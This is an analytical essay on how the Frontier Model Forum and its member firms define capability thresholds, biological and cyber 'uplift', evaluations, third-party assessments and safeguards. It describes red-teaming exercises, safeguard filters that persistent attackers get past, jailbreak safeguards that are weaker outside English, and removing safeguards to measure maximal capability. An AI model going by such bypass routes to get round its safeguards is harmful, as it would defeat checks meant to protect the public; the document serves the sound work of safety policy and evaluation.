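Cohere, a developer outside the Forum, objects that the list is too long. It would exclude autonomy, self-replication, radiological and nuclear risks because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. The Forum partly agrees about autonomy, since it describes those risks as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. But the Forum's frameworks are meant for dangers that have not yet appeared, and waiting for mature research would defeat that purpose. The objection has also become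 weaker with time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had. It wrote that the assessments it needed were "more subjective than we would like".

### One model through both steps

Suppose a firm called Northgate builds a model called Kestrel. Northgate follows the Forum's documents, and its enabling capability threshold for cyberattacks is the ability to attack a well-protected company from start to finish without human help. Northgate has to make at least six decisions that the documents leave to the firm.

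1. **Which risks to cover.** Kestrel is also remarkably good at changing people's political opinions. Northgate decides that any harm from this would be slow and reversible, so it sets no threshold for persuasion. The Forum's four features allow that choice, but they would also allow a firm to decide that a manipulated election is impossible to reverse.
2. **Where to set the limit.** Northgate must decide what "well-protected" means. In February 2026 the Forum found limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security, and suggested that the industry might need to agree on it.
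3. **Whether Kestrel has reached it.** In tests, Kestrel breaks into six of ten simulated company networks. They have all the latest security updates but no staff watching for intruders. Northgate could argue that real defenders would have stopped most of these attacks, or that six successes are quite enough. The Forum's advice to use cumulative evidence does not settle the matter. Northgate decides that Kestrel has reached the threshold.
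4. **What to do next.** The Forum describes stronger safeguards at this point as "potentially warranted" and writes that developers "may" consider the second threshold more extensively. Read literally, this does not oblige Northgate to do anything. It nevertheless adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks.
5. **Whether the remaining risk is acceptable.** Outside testers get past the filter in 2 of 100 attempts. Northgate may also take into account how well society could withstand an attack, which the Forum includes in this judgement.
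6. **How to weigh the benefits.** Kestrel could help companies find and repair their own weaknesses. The Forum tells firms to consider such benefits to defenders, but not how much extra risk they justify.

The fifth decision shows how much the choice of wording matters. Northgate could say that its filter "effectively" reduces harm, as Microsoft's phrase requires, since it stops 98% of attempts. Under Amazon's example, it would have to show that malicious users cannot reliably obtain the dangerous ability. For a single attempt, they cannot. But if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will get through at least once with a probability of

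1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

So the filter is reliable against a casual user but not a persistent one. Whether the risk is "sufficiently" small, in OpenAI's phrase, also depends on how much damage a successful attacker could do. Northgate could plausibly claim to have followed the Forum's account of thresholds whether it released Kestrel or held it back.

The Forum does not think developers should settle all of this alone. In a June 2025 report, it called for public discourse on acceptable trade-offs and connected the question to "democratic decision-making". In its report on cyber risks eight months later, it called for outside input from cybersecurity experts, policymakers and "diverse stakeholders", but did not mention public discourse. It did not propose in either report who should organise the discussion, or what a developer with a finished model should do until the public has reached a view.

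In practice, the firms decide. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Yet Anthropic wants third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate across the industry. It warns that one actor's view of good mitigation may be "very different from another's".

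## "Significant uplift" as a test of the Forum's definitions

The Forum's members have come closest to a common limit when dealing with biological weapons. In its May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members' safety frameworks contained "slight variations on the same core" limit. A model reaches that limit if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Developers call the extra ability a model gives someone "uplift", and the Forum named this limit the "non-expert uplift" threshold.

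In effect, the Forum made "significant uplift" an enabling capability threshold rather than a bar to release, because information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as lack of access to a laboratory. If the Forum can settle the meaning of any contested term, it should be able to settle this one, because six firms had already written much the same promise.

### Six wordings of one threshold

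The Forum printed its members' wordings, as of May 2025, in an appendix. The table splits each wording into whom the model helps, how much it helps and what that help is compared with. Where a firm has several levels, the table shows those nearest to the core threshold.

| Member firm | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | "Material uplift", enough to succeed "reliably" | Other public research or tools |
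| Anthropic | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science or engineering) | "Significantly assist" | "2023-level online resources" |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability to do harm | Not in this wording |
| Meta | "Small cells" of low or moderate skill | Enough to "succeed" at complex work, or to do it "consistently" | Not in this wording |
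| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor" (High level) or a "low-skilled actor" (Critical level) | "Meaningful uplift" (High) or "significantly lowers the barriers" (Critical) | Not in this wording |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

Some of these variations are more than slight. Google DeepMind's "low-resourced actor" could be a trained virologist with no money, while the core threshold concerns people without training. Microsoft mentions a low-skilled actor only at its top level.

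Meta's wording differs most from the others. The Forum wrote that all the thresholds describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but Meta's entry in the Forum's appendix has none of these words. Meta considers whether people end up able to do the work, while the others mostly consider how much a model has helped them. If a model raised a group's chance of success from almost nothing to one in four, most people would call that a large uplift, but Meta could reasonably answer that the group still can't do the work "consistently".

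### What the brief settles

The Forum did rule out some readings of "significant uplift". It found "full consensus" only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. A firm that tested only whether its model helped professional biologists could still claim to have a biosafety threshold, but it could no longer claim that the threshold matched the industry's. Several members also set limits for help to experts or state weapons programmes, and the Forum thinks these may matter too, but it left them out of the core. It didn't say exactly who counts as low-skilled, and Amazon's term, "non-subject matter expert", could include someone with a doctorate in physics.

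The core threshold also requires a comparison with existing tools, so a model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library doesn't reach it, however alarming its answers look. In the same brief, the Forum wrote that only "some" current thresholds assess risk this way, so including the comparison went beyond reporting what its members had in common. The choice favours developers, since an absolute standard would catch some models that a comparative one lets through. But there is a decent reason for it, because restricting a model that adds nothing to existing tools would make nobody much safer.

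The Forum decided that firms should rely on evidence from several tests together. It also listed five abilities, from expert-level scientific reasoning to autonomous research, that would be strong signs that a model has reached the threshold. But it tells firms to ask whether the model does these things "significantly better than other available baseline resources", so the list repeats the word "significantly" without explaining it.

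### How much help is significant

The Forum acknowledged that because "significant" is ambiguous, developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable, and that this subjectivity could make it hard to compare firms. Elsewhere in the brief, it described the threshold as a meaningful reduction in the "expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled person needs. Developers must still decide whether saving time is enough, because a model could save people a lot of time without making them any more likely to succeed.

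Part of the problem is a lack of evidence. According to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (2025), the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, funded a large laboratory study of whether AI helps non-experts with expert-level biological tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. They consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

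In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it. On one task the AI group did better, by 68.8% to 55.3%, and finished about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A firm that counts completed sequences would conclude that the models gave no uplift, while one that uses the pooled estimate would find a modest and uncertain uplift. A firm that counts time saved, as the Forum's brief allows, could call the six days saved on a single task meaningful.

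Hong and colleagues found no statistically "significant" difference in completed sequences, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap. Significance in this sense depends partly on the size of the trial, so a large enough trial could detect a gain of one percentage point and a small one could miss a gain of ten. This trial turned out to be too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They cite the Forum on the lack of consensus about what counts as meaningful help to novices.

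*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based work, found a much larger effect. Novices tackled difficult biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The researchers had expert results for four sets of problems, and on three of these the novices with AI beat the experts, who had worked without it.

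Both studies used models from around mid-2025 and kept AI away from the comparison group, so the baseline is unlikely to explain the difference. The kind of task probably explains more of it, because answering a hard biology question takes different skills from making an experiment work. Some members' thresholds reflect this. Amazon requires that a person could succeed "reliably", and the Forum suggests that such wording may be important for judging whether real harm is plausible. But the Forum doesn't say how far a firm may discount good results on computer-based tasks because people struggled in a laboratory.

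A firm also can't easily run a long trial before each release. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the laboratory trial's co-authors wrote that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight-week trial ended.

A single figure for all tests would arguably be a bad rule, because a gain of 15 points on an easy task may matter less than a gain of two points on the step that almost everyone fails. The brief leaves out a request the Forum could still have made, which is for each firm to choose its own figure and publish it in advance, along with its task and comparison group. Outsiders could then have checked whether a firm kept to its own meaning of "significant".

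### Fixed and moving baselines

The size of an uplift also depends on what a person would have used instead of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic chose fixed baselines: OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023. Amazon compares its models with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its baseline changes over time.

In its June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum set out the case for and against fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI, and a firm may find it hard to keep to if its competitors don't. A moving baseline accounts for such changes but may allow what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to cross a limit but the total still grows.

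The Forum has not chosen between a fixed and a moving baseline. If "other available resources" in the core threshold means resources available today, the baseline moves, and OpenAI and Anthropic would fall outside the consensus that the Forum built partly on their frameworks. The Forum can't have intended that, because in the same brief it credits a fixed year with preventing a "shifting goalpost" and calls the right baseline an open question.

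It is also unclear whether the available resources include other AI models. Microsoft counts "open-weights" models, which anyone can download, and Meta counts other frontier models. Amazon's framework gives internet search as an example of such a resource. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already released, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

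### An invented example

Suppose a firm tests novices on a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, and has decided that a gain of 15 percentage points is significant. In this invented example, 10% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 18% with the tools of 2023, 30% with today's tools, and 36% with the firm's new model.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift | 15-point trigger |
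|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 10% | 36% | 26 points | Crossed |
| 2023 tools | 18% | 36% | 18 points | Crossed |
| Today's tools | 30% | 36% | 6 points | Not crossed |

The firm can reach either answer with the same model, task and trigger. It could also change the answer by measuring uplift as a ratio. The new model makes success 3.6 times as likely as in 2021, twice as likely as in 2023 and 1.2 times as likely as today. If the firm had set its trigger at "more than twice as likely", the model would cross it only against the 2021 baseline.

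The example also shows why a firm might not want a fixed baseline. If 30% of novices succeed with a different model, the same share as with today's tools, that model adds nothing. But measured against 2021, its uplift is 20 points, which crosses the trigger. This will happen more often as the reference year gets older.

A moving baseline has the opposite fault, which appears over several releases. Suppose four models come out one after another, and each developer compares its model with the best tool already on the market.

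| Release | Success with the best existing tool | Success with the new model | Uplift over existing tools | Uplift over 2023 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 36% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Second | 36% | 46% | 10 points | 28 points |
| Third | 46% | 58% | 12 points | 40 points |
| Fourth | 58% | 72% | 14 points | 54 points |

No release adds 15 points, so every developer can truthfully report that its model gave no significant uplift over existing tools. Meanwhile, the success rate has risen from 30% to 72%. Measured against the 2023 baseline, all four releases would have crossed the trigger. A developer could publish both comparisons to show how much its own model added and how far the total had risen. The Forum's documents would allow this but neither recommend nor require it.

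### When the baseline is a competitor

A company can use a fixed baseline for the first threshold and still use a moving one for the second. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that all six of the Forum's members referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk that their models add relative to competitors' models. OpenAI measured a model's abilities against the tools of 2021, but its framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time combined a 2023 baseline with a similar exception.

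OpenAI's conditions required it to confirm the competitor's conduct rigorously, announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's, and judge that the change did not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. If a competitor's filter let through 40 of every 100 dangerous requests and OpenAI's let through 2, OpenAI could weaken its filter to let through 39 and still be more protective. The limit on how far it could weaken its safeguards therefore depends mostly on the word "meaningfully", which is as unclear as "significant".

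The argument for such exceptions is that strict safeguards achieve little if a bad actor can simply use another model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the bad actor knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing by using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models can have complementary strengths. They also warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone. They note that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

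The Forum called for harmonised practice and suggested, as one approach, that developers commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. It didn't specify whether that baseline is the best current practice, the average or the worst. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline moves too, but only towards greater safety. If the Forum meant the weakest practice on the market, its proposal would permit the risk creep it was meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear what harmonised practice should entail.

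### The cyber report

The Frontier Model Forum had a chance to be more exact in its February 2026 report on cyber risks, published nine months after the biosafety brief. The report described an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly enables people with limited cybersecurity expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack autonomously.

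The first is no more exact than its biological counterpart. The Forum repeated its passage on the ambiguity of "significant" almost word for word, including that it "may be useful" to agree on a meaning. It dropped the discussion of baselines, although it still told firms to compare a model with "other available baseline resources". As of January 2026, the members' wordings also fit the description less well than they did in biology. Only Microsoft mentioned a low-skilled attacker. Amazon described someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, and the other four did not specify a level of skill. Google DeepMind's threshold was "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, without specifying how much uplift is sufficient or who receives it.

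The Forum did ask whether to measure uplift for one attacker or for all attackers together, a question it had not raised in the biosafety brief. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises each novice's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%. That gain of one percentage point would fall below almost any trigger, but if 10,000 novices each make an attempt, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 100 to 200. The Forum left the question open, so a firm can still call a small gain per person insignificant without considering how many people will have the model.

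The second threshold is an improvement, at least as the Forum first states it. An evaluator checks whether the model completes an attack "without human intervention" and doesn't have to estimate what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021 or decide whether a gain is significant. Meta and OpenAI had already written thresholds of this kind for end-to-end automated attacks on well-defended targets. Evaluators would still have to agree on how well defended the target must be, but two outsiders who watched the same test would have a fair chance of reaching the same answer.

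At the start of the report's next section, however, the Forum restates the threshold as the ability to "automate, or scale up, portions or the entirety" of an attack. A model that needs a person to complete one difficult step meets this second wording but not the first. A model that automates only one step also meets the second wording, so the threshold might cover many ordinary programming assistants.

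## What counts as an evaluation

To apply a threshold, a developer must know what its model can do, and it usually promises to find out by "evaluating" the model. Eight of the 23 issue briefs and technical reports that the Frontier Model Forum had published by September 2026 deal mainly with evaluation. The word needed clarifying because developers used it, and the related term "red teaming", for very different activities.

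The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* (October 2023) defined red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or "infrastructural threats". It illustrated the definition with very different exercises from the Forum's four founders. Microsoft had more than 50 of its own specialists probe its Bing chatbot in weekly rounds. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, and collected about 500,000 that drew offensive replies. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Each company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model, but a reader who knew only that could not tell whether the company had tested for offensive replies or for help with causing biological harm.

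### Two taxonomies

On 20 December 2024 the Forum published two briefs that sort evaluations into types. The more general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, observed that evaluations differed substantially in "methods, purpose, and terminology". It described safety evaluations as tests that aim to measure at least one safety-relevant capability or behaviour of a model or system, and sorted them by method and objective.

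| Sorted by | Type | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Benchmark evaluation | Standard questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring, that allow comparison between models |
| Method | Red-teaming exercise | A structured search for flaws, often by people who imitate attackers |
| Method | Controlled trial | A comparison between people who have the model and people who do not |
| Objective | Maximal capability evaluation | Finding the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards |
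| Objective | Safeguard evaluation | Finding which harmful abilities users can still reach afterwards |
| Objective | Uplift study | Finding how much the model adds to what people could do without it |

The most useful distinction is between maximal capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations. Suppose a model answers only 5 of 100 dangerous questions. It may be unable to answer the other 95, or it may be able to but refuse. If it is refusing, someone who bypasses the safeguards will get the answers. In the Forum's scheme, a developer measures maximal capability after training the model to follow instructions but before adding safeguards. The testers may train the model further, write better prompts or connect it to other software. The developer evaluates the safeguards later, and again whenever it changes them or gives the model a new tool. Under the Forum's definitions, a firm that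 has tested the model only with safeguards can't call the result its maximal capability.

"Maximal" has a limit, though, because the Forum wants testers to imagine a specific attacker with limited resources, such as a thief who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. The developer's choice of attacker therefore partly determines how capable the model appears.

The Forum did less to settle the meaning of red teaming. In the general taxonomy, it replaced its own definition with one from an October 2023 White House executive order, which describes a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had already called the order's definition "strikingly vague", partly because it did not specify which undesirable behaviours testers should look for. The Forum gave a third definition in its biology brief, published the same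 day as the taxonomy, with back-and-forth interaction with the model as a key element.

A model that does well in a university biology exam may be of little use to someone who wants to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's biology taxonomy therefore distinguishes tests of general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge needed at some stage of creating a biological threat, and a model's ability to carry out such work without human involvement. The Forum also listed 18 published evaluations. Twelve used benchmarks, including seven that used nothing else. Only six included a controlled study, the method that measures what people can do with a model.

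The Frontier Model Forum did not specify in either brief how much testing an "evaluation" covers. Its April 2025 report on capability assessments used the word for a structured test of a model's capabilities in one domain, and "assessment" for the whole procedure, including the analysis of results. Government testing institutes have a similar problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defined an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It acknowledged that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. Its usage is also wider than its definition, since it counts uplift studies as evaluations even though the tasks in those studies are given to people. A firm that promises the public an evaluation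 might therefore be committing itself to one set of questions or a whole research programme.

### Three ways to assess a capability

In the April 2025 report, the Forum described three common kinds of assessment, which range from cheap and indirect to expensive and fairly direct.

In a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed, mostly on automated benchmarks. It can clear the new model if that model is less capable than an older one that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as an older one that needed safeguards and gets similar ones. The tests take only days, but their result is no more reliable than the older model's assessment. If the developer missed a dangerous ability then, it will probably miss it again. Benchmarks can also overlook new kinds of ability. For example, a model that has learned to operate a computer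 could score lower than its predecessor on a biology quiz and still be more useful to an attacker. The Forum would therefore have experts examine such abilities separately.

When a model seems far from a threshold, the Forum accepts modest improvements without a full assessment, so small gains can add up over several releases, as they do with a moving baseline. As a remedy, the Forum mentions deciding in advance how large a gain or how long an interval will trigger a full assessment. This works only if the firm measures the gain or interval from the last full assessment rather than from the latest model.

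A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views about what prevents people from causing severe harm. In an invented case, an attack has three steps, and a novice completes them with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 80%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036

or 3.6%. A model that made success at the first and last steps certain would raise this only to 5%, while one that raised the middle step to 50% would raise it to 36%. The developer therefore tests the middle step. If the model gives little help there, the developer can argue that the barrier would remain even if everyone had the model.

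That argument fails if the experts chose the wrong barrier or if attackers can get around it. The Forum gives the example of a model that is poor at devising new biological threats but helps in ways that nobody tested. It also warns that attackers could combine two models with different strengths, or improve a model's performance later with better tools. A high score is not conclusive either, because a model can remove one barrier and leave others in place. The developer must also decide how much help removes a barrier. The Forum suggests that a novice who performs well below expert level, even with the model, has not overcome the barrier. It admits that this assumes such novices pose no unacceptable risk.

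In a threat simulation assessment, such as the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues, people or models act out a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes. The Forum calls these assessments the most direct measure of risk widely available. A poor performance may mean only that the study was too small, as that trial was. A good performance may overstate the danger, because the researchers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. The Forum doubts that developers can afford such a study for every model and suggests using these studies as periodic checks on the state of AI in general.

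With any of these methods, a developer could choose its tests or its scoring after seeing the results. Preregistration, which means writing down the plan beforehand, makes that harder. The Forum wrote that some developers "may also at times choose" it, but that it may sometimes be undesirable because flaws in an experiment often appear only once testing is under way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice. The Network also answers the Forum's worry well by letting evaluators revise their methods as they go if they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

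### Who counts as a third party

An outside tester has less reason than a developer to want a model to pass. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives such testers three functions. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, apply different methods of their own, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Filling a gap in the developer's team is a different job from checking that team's conclusions, but a firm could report either as a third-party assessment.

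The Forum did not define "third party". It named the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research as examples, and listed "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment. But it also wrote that open-ended assessment, in which assessors choose their own methods, can involve "internal assessors" who are sufficiently independent of the teams that test and protect the model. Most readers would not call staff from a separate department a third party, because they still work for the company that wants to release the model, though they may well find mistakes that the original team missed.

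*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a higher standard. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that would hold up even against deception. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Forum, which expressly left auditing out of its report, but the public may not notice the difference between an assessed model and an audited one.

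The two documents differ most on access. The Forum wants assessors to have relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary". How much that is depends on the job:

- To repeat a test, assessors may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules.
- To run their own tests, they may need only a representative version and existing documents, though a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".
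- To test safeguards, they may need a model with representative safeguards in place and a list of known weaknesses.

The Forum has good reason to be cautious, because a careless assessor could leak a model or instructions for misusing it. But in practice, the developer decides what is necessary, and an assessor cannot easily ask for a document without knowing it exists.

The Forum was even less definite about publication. It expects assessors to abide by confidentiality agreements and to report their results comprehensively, but does not say to whom. It left for future work the "protocols for sharing findings" that protect commercial information. A developer could commission an assessment, receive an alarming result and keep it private without contradicting the Forum's text.

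OpenAI's account of these assessments has shifted since the Forum's report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) says that they "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims, which is close to the Forum's wording. The introduction to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions only additional evidence. This more modest description better suits an assessor who sees only part of the developer's work.

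### How much to disclose

The Forum has been more specific about publishing the results of biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information by who should receive it.

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, type of method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, main results and limitations |
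| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| Those directly responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

The tiers are precautionary, so firms should share information more widely only when they have "high confidence" that doing so won't help attackers or draw their attention to a weakness. Firms can share details of an exploitable weakness with a wider audience once the developer has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

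The result of an evaluation can also affect how much the public learns. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall level of risk. It reports that some experts want greater openness when a firm claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim. Both positions make sense on security grounds, but together they give the public the least detail about the most worrying models.

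Readers can't judge a reassuringly low score unless they know how hard the testers tried to get a high one, but the Forum put the methods for enhancing a model in the middle tier. Many of the experts it consulted wanted those methods to be public, and the Forum suggested publishing at least rough indications, such as the hours spent. In 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* said that assessments increasingly need to disclose the methods used to draw out a model's capabilities, along with the system tested, its tools, the resources available and checks on the results. If OpenAI means disclosure to the public, it now asks for more than the Forum did.

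*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, starts from the opposite default, "to maximize transparency". But according to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute also accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive details about weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. Under the Canadian default, an evaluator needs a reason to withhold a detail, while under the Forum's tiers it needs confidence that publishing the detail is safe.

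*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, which made the three Forum members' results hard to compare. The Forum had published its tiers only weeks or months earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tiers' effect.

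### Testing in other languages

Before July 2026, the Forum paid little attention to the language of a test in its main documents on evaluation. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* pointed out that tests in English can miss dangers because a model's safeguards may be weaker in another language, and the model may draw on technical knowledge that exists mainly in that language. The Forum cited joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. AI systems that graded the answers also disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

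The brief adds to the definition of uplift by calling for separate baselines for different languages. If a comparison group can search the web only in English, researchers may misjudge what a speaker of another language could do without the model. The Forum also wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, so that they can tell which one failed.

The world has more than 7,000 languages, too many for developers to test in depth, so the Forum proposes full testing for a few high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It wants results for each language, not one overall score. Suppose a model refuses 99% of 900 dangerous requests in English and 60% of 100 in another language. Its overall refusal rate is 95.1%, even though two in five requests in the second language succeed. The Forum does not name the priority languages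 or set the minimum level, so two firms could follow its proposal and test quite different sets of languages.

### "We will evaluate the model before deployment"

Suppose Northgate, the invented developer of Kestrel, makes this promise about a successor that seems only slightly more capable. The table shows the least and most demanding conduct that the Forum's documents would support.

| Choice | Cheapest | Most demanding |
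|---|---|---|
| Method | Automated benchmarks and a comparison with Kestrel | All three kinds of assessment, including a trial with novices |
| Object of the test | The new model | The model without safeguards and the finished product, with new tests after changes |
| Testers | Northgate's own staff | Also outsiders who choose their own methods |
| Plan | Northgate can revise it during testing | Northgate writes it down before testing |
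| Languages | English | Several, with native speakers who know the subject |
| Time | A few days | Weeks or months |

The least demanding column follows the April 2025 report, in which the Forum says that relative assessments are often sufficient for models with only incremental improvements. Northgate would have to do more under the Forum's July 2024 guidance. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls it essential to evaluate the finished system as well as the model when the system has added safeguards. It also recommends testing several wordings of each prompt, and both ordinary use and deliberate attack. On these points, the Forum's first general advice on evaluation was stricter than the minimum in its later and much longer report.

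Northgate might run none of these assessments on a weaker model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers may exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, unless the models have specialised abilities. Developers also typically skip the assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier, and the Forum treats this early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it relies on forecasting a model's ability rather than testing it. If Northgate had promised without qualification to evaluate every model, skipping the assessments would break that promise.

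"Before deployment" is flexible too. When early results suggest minimal risk, the Forum allows some deployments while in-house testing continues, including early access for trusted partners and controlled experiments with users. The Forum calls these "limited deployments", so a firm that let partners use a model before it had finished testing would, by the Forum's definition, have deployed the model before testing was complete. The firm could reply that it had promised to finish only before general release. To rule out that reply, the firm would have to specify in its promise which tests it will complete before each group gets access.

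Members sometimes do much more than the minimum. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as its outside partners. Even thorough testing may not produce a clear answer, as Anthropic found when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research.

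The least demanding form of evaluation also looks increasingly outdated by members' own standards. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI wrote that many earlier evaluations had treated models "like chatbots", giving them prompts that imitated a user's question. A model that can use tools and work on long tasks may do things that these tests would not reveal, and Northgate's benchmarks could consist entirely of such questions.

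## What counts as an adequate safeguard

When tests show that a model has reached a threshold, its developer has to add safeguards and decide whether they are good enough. *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 technical report, defines mitigations as protective measures "with the goal of reducing the risk" of severe harm. This definition depends on a measure's purpose, not its effectiveness, so a filter intended to reduce that risk would count as a mitigation even if it blocked nothing.

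The Forum covered only measures that change a model or the system around it, and left out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. A developer could therefore have every kind of safeguard on the Forum's list and still leave the model poorly protected against theft.

### Five classes of safeguard

The Forum sorts safeguards into five classes and is candid about the limits of each.

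| Class | Example | How it lowers risk | A limit the Forum admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing material about weapons from the training data | The model doesn't learn it | A model may work out dangerous things by combining harmless facts |
| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | The model has the ability but declines to use it | The training changes surface behaviour and leaves the ability in place |
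| Detection and intervention | A classifier, which is a separate program that checks requests and answers | It blocks dangerous exchanges that the model would have allowed | Catching more dangerous requests tends to mean blocking more harmless ones |
| Access control | Checking who users are before giving them a less restricted version | Unknown users don't get the riskier abilities | The checks can intrude on privacy and hinder legitimate research |
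| Ecosystem support | Supporting better screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | An attack is harder even for someone who has a model's help | Developers often aren't the main actors, so much depends on other people |

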